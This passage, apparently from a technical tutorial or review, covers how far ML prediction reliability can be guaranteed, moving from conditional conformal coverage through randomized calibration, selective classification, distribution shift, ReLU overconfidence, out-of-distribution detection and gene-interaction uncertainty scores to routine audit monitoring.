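1 − α + m / ((n + 1) · P(G)),

where P(G) is the group's share of the population. With 1,000 cases, five groups and a target of 90%, the coverage in a group that makes up 10% of the population is between 90% and 95%. For a group that makes up 3%, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so the sets for that group could be much larger than necessary. A randomised version has exactly 90% coverage in every group.

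Gibbs and colleagues improve on ordinary quantile regression, which can fall well short of the target coverage even with samples that seem large. For very flexible classes of functions, their method can't guarantee the target coverage, but it estimates the coverage it will achieve. Like those of split conformal prediction, these guarantees average over possible calibration samples.

Another option is to limit how unevenly the misses are distributed. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, let the miss rate vary between neighbourhoods and mainly limit its root mean square. If every neighbourhood has a miss rate of 10%, the average and the root mean square are both 10%. If 10% of neighbourhoods have a miss rate of 100% and the rest have none, the average is still 10% but the root mean square is 32%.

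Squaring gives high miss rates more weight. If the average miss rate is limited to 10%, up to 20% of neighbourhoods could have a miss rate of 50%, compared with at most 4% if the root mean square is limited to 10%. Lee and Ren report that their sets are about the same size as those from ordinary conformal prediction where the ordinary method already has good conditional coverage. But a patient still doesn't know whether her own neighbourhood is among the 4%.

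### Random forecasts

*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) claims that calibration for individuals is possible if the forecasts are randomized. The claim concerns models that predict a whole distribution for a numerical outcome. Such a model is individually calibrated if, for each input separately, the outcome falls below the predicted median 50% of the time, below the 90th percentile 90% of the time, and so on.

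A model without randomness can be calibrated for individuals only by stating the exact true distribution at each input. No test on a finite data set can confirm that it does. If the model passes a test with some probability, there is another population in which it passes with at least that probability but is badly calibrated for individuals.

Adding randomness to a forecast changes what its probabilities refer to. Suppose a model predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 mmHg, and the true figure is 12. A fixed median of 10 is always too low. If the model adds a random shift between −10 and 10, the true figure falls below the stated median for 40% of the shifts. With shifts between −50 and 50, this rises to 48%. Calibration improves because the noise is much larger than the error, but that noise also makes the forecasts much less useful.

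In an extreme case, a doctor could toss a coin for each patient and report a median survival time of either zero days or 200 years. Each patient's survival would then fall below the stated median half the time, even though the doctor knew nothing about them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a trivial forecaster of this kind exists for most tasks, so they train their models to make forecasts that are sharp (concentrated near the true value) as well as calibrated.

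Training a forecaster for individual calibration can be useful when someone might exploit its systematic errors. In a simulation by Zhao and colleagues, a bank approved loans based on forecasts of credit risk, and customers exploited the forecaster's mistakes. The bank lost less when the forecaster was trained for individual calibration. On a crime data set, this training also reduced the calibration error for protected groups without anyone specifying the groups in advance.

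However, it doesn't give a patient what she wants, because the 50% describes what would happen if the doctor drew many random forecasts for her. She receives only one, and it may be far too high or too low. Averaging many draws would give her a steadier forecast, but the average would no longer be individually calibrated. The lower bound of Barber and colleagues also applies to randomly chosen intervals.

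### Certainty when all remaining rules agree

Under strong assumptions, some individual predictions can be guaranteed correct. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the case where some rule in a known class is always correct. The auditor removes every rule that gets any training case wrong. The correct rule is never removed, so if all the remaining rules give a new input the same label, that label is correct. If they disagree, the system withholds its prediction. Rivest and Sloan had studied a similar model in 1988.

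Suppose each input is a single number, and the true rule labels every input at or above some unknown threshold as positive. The training data contain negatives at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and positives at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The threshold must therefore be above 0.4 and no higher than 0.6. An input of 0.35 is certainly negative, and one of 0.65 is certainly positive. An input of 0.5 would be positive if the threshold were 0.45 and negative if it were 0.55, so the system withholds its prediction.

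The auditor can check this without listing all the rules. She can add the new input to the training data, first as a positive and then as a negative, and see each time whether any rule in the class fits all the cases. If only one of the two labels works, that label is certain. For example, no threshold fits the data if 0.65 is negative, because 0.6 is positive.

With more training data, the system rarely has to withhold a prediction. Suppose it has 999 training cases and the new case comes from the same source. The prediction is uncertain only if the new case is closer to the true threshold than every other case on its side. Only two of the 1,000 cases can be that close, one on each side, so the probability is about 0.2%.

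Unlike a probability of 99.8%, this is a guarantee about one particular prediction, but it depends entirely on the assumptions. The next table shows how the regions of certainty change under different assumptions about the same seven training cases.

| Assumption | Certainly negative | Certainly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, all training labels right | up to 0.4 | from 0.6 |
| Threshold, at most one training label wrong | up to 0.3 | from 0.7 |
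| Positives form one interval, all training labels right | up to 0.4 | from 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Any rule possible, all training labels right | the four negative training inputs | the three positive training inputs |

In the second row, the auditor keeps every threshold that gets at most one training case wrong. For example, a threshold of 0.35 is still possible because the label at 0.4 may be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) extends guarantees of correctness in this way to noisy data and to training sets that an attacker has altered. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) contrasts these guarantees with certificates of stability, which show only that an attacker who can alter a limited amount of the training data could not have changed the prediction.

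The class of rules in the third row allows very high values to be negative again, so an input of 0.9 is no longer certainly positive. An auditor who wrongly assumed a threshold would still certify it as positive, and the seven training cases would not reveal the mistake. Data can sometimes show that an assumption is false. For example, no threshold would fit if there were a negative case at 0.75. But finding a threshold that fits doesn't prove that the true rule is a threshold.

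The last row resembles the impossibility result for conditional coverage, because without a restriction on the possible rules, the training data determine nothing about a new input. Large neural networks come close to this situation because they can usually fit all their training cases together with a new input, whichever label it is given. Almost no prediction would therefore be certain.

Certainty is also impossible when the outcome is noisy, because no rule is always right. A guarantee can then establish at most that a prediction agrees with the best available rule, as the trust-score theorem does under its own assumptions.

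## Inputs unlike the training data

Binomial bounds and conformal guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the audit cases. In a hospital, this assumption can fail when a once rare kind of patient becomes common, a new scanner produces darker images of the same diseases, or a disease appears that the classifier has no label for. An auditor can often correct for a change in the mix of patients using the labelled cases she already has, but she may need new labelled cases for the darker images. Her old cases provide no evidence about a new disease.

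### Changed proportions

Suppose group B, which makes up 5% of the high band and has a 30% error rate, grows to 40% of the band. Group A's error rate stays at 0.5%. The error rate of the whole band rises from 2% to

0.60 × 0.0053 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.123,

although no single case has become harder. The 95% upper bound of 3.2% is now far too low. If an undetected error costs as much as ten checks, the system should no longer issue the whole band, because 12.3% is above the threshold of 10%.

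The auditor can correct the estimate without new labels by reweighting the audit cases. Each case gets a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 for A and 0.40/0.05 = 8 for B. The weighted number of errors is 3 × 0.63 + 9 × 8, or about 74, and the weighted number of cases is still 600, so the corrected error rate is 12.3%. She only needs each group's current share, which she can get by counting unlabelled cases.

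The estimate is much less precise than the old one because it depends almost entirely on 30 cases. Group B's true error rate could be from 17% to 48%, so the band's could be from about 7% to 20%. Reweighting also leaves A and B with the same score, although an auditor who can tell the groups apart does better to treat them differently. For 600 new high-band cases, the total burden, with errors converted to an equivalent number of checks, would be about 740 checks if everything were issued, 600 if everything were checked, and about 260 if only B were checked, including the errors left in A.

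A similar correction works when the shares of the *classes* change but the images within each class do not. The auditor multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the retinal scans that Kalita and Singh used, 47% of the training images were healthy and 8% showed drusen, which are deposits under the retina. In the test images, each of the four classes made up 25%. If a network gives 60% to "healthy", 30% to "drusen" and 5% to each of the other two classes, the correction changes "healthy" to 23% and "drusen" to 66%, making "drusen" the predicted class.

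If the new class shares are unknown, the auditor can estimate them from unlabelled cases by expectation-maximisation. She corrects the probabilities using a first guess at the shares, averages the corrected probabilities over the new cases to update the guess, and repeats until the shares stop changing. On the retinal scans, the networks' average consistency score was about 0.3 higher than their accuracy. Correcting for the class shares closed about 40% of this gap, so the change in shares explains only part of why so many wrong answers were stable.

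Reweighting fails for a kind of input that the audit set doesn't contain, because there are no cases of it to reweight. Suppose 10% of the cases in the high band are a disease that the classifier has no label for. The classifier gets all of them wrong, so the band's error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 10% = 11.8%. If the remaining cases keep their old proportions, any estimate based on the audit set is still 2%.

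### Familiar labels on changed inputs

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. Reweighting works here too if the old and new inputs overlap. The auditor can train a model to distinguish new inputs from old ones, using equal numbers of each. If the model gives an old case a probability p of being new, the case's weight is p/(1 − p), so an old case with an 80% probability gets a weight of four. But if every new image is darker than every old one, the model can distinguish them perfectly, and all the old cases get weights near zero.

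Without usable weights, the auditor has to rely on confidence falling along with accuracy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this on images, text and online advertising data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* In the main image tests, they applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling kept calibration error low on ordinary and mildly distorted images, but the error rose sharply under stronger distortion. The temperature corrected for the networks' usual overconfidence, and distortion made them more overconfident.

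Ensembles of ten networks stayed better calibrated than the other methods under strong distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come only from their size. The ensembles' probabilities still became less accurate as the distortion grew.

Later tests suggest that covariate shift harms the predicted probabilities more than the ranking of predictions. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, softmax remained among the best scores for finding errors on changed images. It also still ranked predictions fairly well on Kalita and Singh's corrupted images, although noise had made those networks badly overconfident. An auditor who can label a few hundred of the changed inputs should therefore first try recalibrating the existing score.

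### Confidence far from the data

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the confidence of such a network approaches 100% along almost every direction outward. They start from any input x and multiply it by a growing number α:

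1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.
2. A straight path can't return to a convex region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually enters one and stays there.
3. In that last region, the logit of class k is s_k·α + a_k, where the slope s_k depends on the direction of x. The class with the largest slope overtakes all others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
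4. The softmax function turns a lead that grows without limit into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose the two logits in the last region are 2α + 1 and 1.5α + 3. They are equal at α = 4, where the confidence is 50%. At α = 10 the first logit leads by 3 and the confidence is 95%, and at α = 20 it leads by 8 and the confidence is 99.97%. The training data affect this growth only by fixing the slopes. With temperature scaling at T = 2, the confidence still reaches 99.97%, but at α = 36. The argument fails if two classes have exactly the same slopes in a region, but this hardly ever happens in a trained network.

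Hein and colleagues checked the theorem by scaling up images of random noise. For a typical noise image, a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence when the pixel values were multiplied by 8.1, and a network for handwritten digits did so at 1.5. The theorem doesn't directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum. But when they moved the scaled images back into the valid range, ordinary networks still classified at least 98.7% of them with more than 95% confidence.

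Other kinds of network don't have this problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ·distance²), one for each training case. Far from all the training cases, every term is close to zero, so all classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues proved that with K classes each probability is within ε of 1/K if the squared distance to the nearest training case is at least

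(1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With γ = 1, A = 100 and ten classes, every class gets between 9% and 11% at any distance above 2.64. This is the behaviour an auditor wants, but such networks are rarely accurate enough on photographs to replace the usual ones.

In 2020, Agustinus Kristiadi, Matthias Hein and Philipp Hennig showed that a Laplace approximation can keep a ReLU network's confidence below 100%, even when applied only to the last layer. The lead of the winning class still grows with α, but its standard deviation grows at the same rate. If the lead is 0.5α and its standard deviation is 0.4α, the confidence levels off at about 88%. A system with a confidence threshold of 80% would still issue the prediction.

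Hein and colleagues instead trained the network to give low-confidence predictions on noise. Noise images made up half of each training batch, and the training penalised confidence on them and on versions with small changes chosen to raise confidence as much as possible. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from pictures of house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981. For photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training images, it barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852. Training on one kind of unfamiliar input may not help a network detect another.

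### Why density estimates fail

Auditors can also apply the density criterion by estimating how common an input is and withholding predictions about rare ones. For images, they can use a generative model that learns the distribution of the training images and computes a likelihood for each new one.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed that a generative model's likelihoods can be a badly misleading guide to whether an input resembles the training data. A model called Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and likelihood was measured in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits on average, but images of house numbers needed only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 such values, so on geometric average the model gave house numbers a density about 2^3300 times as high as the photographs.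 A system that withheld predictions at low likelihoods would reject ordinary photographs before house numbers.

The same error occurred in two other types of generative model, and averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't remove it. In the reverse test, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by comparing means and variances. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but they vary less. Suppose a model has correctly learned that its training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For new data with mean 0 and variance v, the average log density under the model is

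−½ log(2π) − v/2.

The average log density is −1.42 for data like the training data (v = 1) and −1.04 for foreign data with v = 0.25. The foreign data have a higher density because they lie closer to the centre, and small differences like this add up over thousands of pixel values. As the explanation predicts, making images greyer raised their likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also describes the failure as most common for foreign data that are "simpler" than the training set.

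Even a perfect density model can give a high density to inputs unlike its training data. For example, the density of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers is highest where every number is 0, but random draws are nearly always at a distance between 53 and 58 from that point. An input of all zeros is therefore suspicious because its density is far higher than that of typical draws.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, used this fact to build a test that flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. It detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases from their earlier paper. But a test of likelihood alone can't detect foreign inputs whose likelihoods are in the ordinary range. In the earlier paper, a model trained on ImageNet assigned CIFAR photographs only modestly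 higher likelihoods than ImageNet photographs, so many of the CIFAR photographs would probably pass the test.

### When a detector can be learned

A detector trained only on ordinary data has to work on foreign inputs too. Zhen Fang and colleagues asked in 2022 when this is possible, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) continues their work. The task counts as learnable if a detector given enough ordinary cases comes close to the best possible detector for every foreign source under consideration. The 2024 paper concludes that there may be no method that achieves this in all scenarios, but that it is possible in some.

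When foreign inputs overlap with ordinary ones, developers cannot work out from ordinary training data alone which inputs a detector should flag. Suppose ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all new inputs are foreign. If the foreign ones are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, they are five times as common as ordinary ones between 0.9 and 1, so the best detector flags that range. If they are instead spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the best detector flags inputs from 0 to 0.1 and accepts those from 0.9 to 1. The ordinary training data are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help. If foreign inputs never lie between 0 and 1, the detector only has to learn where the ordinary range ends.

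Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single number of training cases to be enough for every problem in a family, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the problem. For example, if a gap separates foreign inputs from ordinary ones, a narrower gap may take more cases to find, so that some number is enough for each gap but no single number is enough for all of them. The result is of limited use in an audit, because an auditor who has never seen the foreign inputs doesn't know how wide the gap is, and so can't tell how many cases are enough.

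*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more practical objection that most detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a new source. These detectors use the features or logits of a classifier that learned to separate known classes. A distance between features measures whether the classifier represents an input in an unusual way, and a softmax score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose.

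In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training didn't require features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in the network's last layer. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. The logits can't recover the difference, because the network computes them from the same features. The opposite failure occurs when an ordinary input, such as a blurry picture that could be a cat or a truck, gets a low softmax probability.

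Li and colleagues also measured how much a better distance could help. They trained a linear classifier on features of both ordinary and foreign images, though a real detector would never have the foreign ones to train on. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the harder foreign sets from the ordinary images. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier or features from earlier layers might reduce it. In a second test, keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the combinations that worked best for one foreign set made others harder to detect, so an auditor would have to know in advance which kind of foreign images to expect.

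They argue that larger models, ensembles and training on examples of outliers don't solve the underlying problem, though they note that softmax still does about as well as anything on the standard tests. Existing detectors can still be useful, but a good result on one kind of foreign input is weak evidence about another kind. The objection matters most for new classes, where every prediction is wrong. Under covariate shift, an auditor may not need to detect the shift if the score still finds the errors.

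### Abstaining or testing for shift first

Some theoretical methods examine the new, unlabelled inputs before predicting, so they don't need to anticipate what unfamiliar inputs will look like. In 2020, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues studied a learning algorithm that receives labelled training cases and a batch of new inputs, which an adversary may have chosen. The algorithm looks for rules that fit the training data but disagree on many of the new inputs, and withholds its predictions where the rules disagree. The method guarantees few errors on the new inputs, and few withheld predictions if those inputs come from the same source as the training data.

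Suppose the true rule is a threshold, and the training data show only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If inputs from the training source almost never fell in that range, the uncertainty rarely mattered. If 30% of the new inputs fall there, the learner withholds up to 30% of its predictions and can still be right about the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener apply a similar test to single inputs, requiring all rules consistent with the training data to agree.

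A learner can also test for harmful shift and refuse to make any predictions if the test fails. Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan introduced this approach in 2023 as testable learning with distribution shift. The test must pass if the source hasn't changed, and if it passes, the error on the new inputs must be low. It may also pass when the inputs have changed in ways that don't matter for the rule.

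Both approaches assume that some rule in a known class is right, or nearly right, for old and new inputs. They give no protection if the correct answers themselves change. They are also hard to use with large neural networks, which can usually fit the training data while giving a new input either label.

### Unseen combinations of genes

An input can also be unlike the training data even if each of its parts appears there. In *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, Gao (2026) tested reliability scores on models that predict how a cell responds when researchers alter two genes at once. The training data included each gene altered on its own, but not both together. Researchers, and AI agents working for them, increasingly use such predictions to choose which experiments to run.

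The simplest prediction is the sum of the two genes' measured effects, δ_A + δ_B. Gao's score, additive disagreement, is the average absolute difference between this sum and the model's prediction over all measured genes. It is an uncertainty score because a large value means the model predicts a strong interaction that was absent from its training data.

Gao compared eight prediction methods, including the simple sum. In the main data set, Norman, three random splits with 25 test pairs each gave 75 evaluations. A second, Joung–Zhang, had 44 pairs, each held out once. The table gives results on Norman for GEARS, a neural network that uses known relationships between genes. The AUROC measures how well each score identified the quarter of predictions with the largest errors. The last column shows how the average error changed when Gao withheld the most uncertain 20% of predictions.

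| Uncertainty score | AUROC | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive disagreement | 0.989 | −19% |
| Size of the predicted effect | 0.986 | −19% |
| Variance of the prediction across genes | 0.945 | −19% |
| Error on the nearest training case | 0.710 | −5% |
| Variance across three retrained models | 0.708 | −4% |
| Distance to the five nearest training cases | 0.638 | −6% |
| Random numbers | 0.508 | −1% |
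| Mahalanobis distance | 0.463 | +2% |
| Cosine distance to the nearest training case | 0.066 | +12% |

Distances did poorly because both genes in a pair were familiar, so the pair could also resemble the training data. Reversing the sign of the cosine distance would have made it a good score, since the largest errors occurred on the pairs closest to the training data, but nobody would have known to do this in advance.

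Only additive disagreement was reliable across models and data sets. The next table shows the range of its rank correlation with error over seven models, along with the ranges for three other scores. A score that reliably finds errors should have a clearly positive correlation for every model.

| Uncertainty score | Norman | Joung–Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Additive disagreement | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
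| Size of the predicted effect | 0.26 to 0.98 | 0.02 to 0.81 |
| Variance across genes | 0.18 to 0.91 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Distance to nearest cases | −0.22 to 0.43 | −0.47 to 0.31 |

A model's error is the difference between the interaction it predicts and the true one, so the error must be large when the predicted interaction is much larger than the true one. For the gene pair CEBPE and CEBPA, the additive disagreement (the size of the predicted interaction) was 0.087 and the true interaction averaged 0.036 per gene, so the error had to lie between 0.051 and 0.123. The actual error was 0.096. A large predicted interaction can also be correct, in which case the warning is false.

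The near-perfect AUROC for GEARS is less impressive than it looks, because GEARS was worse than the simple sum in all 75 evaluations. An additive disagreement score therefore mostly measures how far GEARS is from a better prediction. Using the sum every time gave an average error of 0.0142, compared with 0.0336 for GEARS and 0.0144 when Gao replaced only the suspicious GEARS predictions with the sum. The sum did better because GEARS predicted interactions badly, not because interactions were small. They made up 68% of the total effect in the Norman dataset.

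Ridge regression, a simple linear method, is a harder test because it beat the sum in 60 of the 75 evaluations. Its additive disagreement had the weakest correlation with error, at 0.53, and replacing its suspicious predictions with the sum raised the average error from 0.0118 to 0.0122. An auditor should therefore compare the accuracy of the model and the baseline before treating disagreement between them as a warning. If the baseline is more accurate, it may be better to use it instead of the model.

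How well a score works also depends on how error is defined. When Gao measured error on only the 20 genes that responded most strongly to each pair, the AUROC of additive disagreement for GEARS fell from 0.990 to 0.619. Additive disagreement can't be computed if a gene is missing from the training data, because there is no measured effect to add. On a third data set with such genes, the size of the predicted effect correlated with error at 0.93 for one model and −0.05 for another. None of the other scores was consistently useful there either.

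### Testing and monitoring

To find out how well a score works under shift, an auditor needs examples of shift that were not used to design the score. If the audit data come from five hospitals, she can choose the score and fit the calibration on three, set the threshold on the fourth, and test everything on the fifth. She then repeats this with each hospital as the final test. If she mixed cases from all five at random before splitting them, she would test only on new patients from hospitals already used in the design.

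The kind of shift matters as much as keeping the cases separate. Kalita and Singh found that adding consistency to confidence barely helped under noise when they had trained the combination without noisy images. Hein and colleagues point out that some earlier detectors used different settings for each foreign test set, or were trained on one of the test sets. An auditor who did the same would be measuring how well the detector recognises problems it had already been tuned or trained on.

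No set of test shifts covers everything that can happen after deployment. Comparing new inputs with old ones can give an early warning, for instance if the proportions of different groups change or if a model can easily distinguish new inputs from old ones. But some changes in the inputs are harmless, and the right answers can change while the inputs stay the same. For example, a new treatment may lower the risk of death for patients with the same measurements.

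Estimates of accuracy from unlabelled cases have a similar weakness. Average thresholded confidence, one method that Kalita and Singh tested, sets a threshold so that the share of audit cases scoring above it equals the audit accuracy. In the running example, 90% of cases score above the low band, so the threshold is that band's upper edge. If only 75% of new cases score above it, the estimated accuracy is 75%. But if group B grows from 5% to 40% of the high band while the bands stay the same size, the estimate stays at 90% even though the true accuracy falls to about 84%.

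The auditor has to keep labelling a random sample of the predictions that the system issues. The cases it withholds often get checked anyway, but they reveal little about the error rate among issued predictions. User complaints are also a poor substitute, because people report only the errors they notice.

Suppose a clerk checks 100 randomly chosen high-band predictions each week, and the auditor investigates if at least six are wrong. At the original 2% error rate, six or more errors occur by chance in about 1.5% of weeks, which would produce nearly one false alarm a year on average. At 12.3%, they occur in about 99% of weeks. Raising the limit to eight errors reduces the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, and the check would still detect the rise to 12.3% in its first week about 94% of the time.

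A sample of this size is much worse at finding rare problems. If a new disease makes up 1% of the accepted cases, there is a 37% chance that 100 checked cases include none of it. Even if one turns up, a single extra error won't trigger the alarm. The clerk should record what kind of case each error was, so that the auditor can notice if the same unfamiliar disease appears in several weekly samples. If outcomes take years to appear, as with five-year survival, the alarm will come years late, and the auditor may need experts to review a sample of cases in the meantime.
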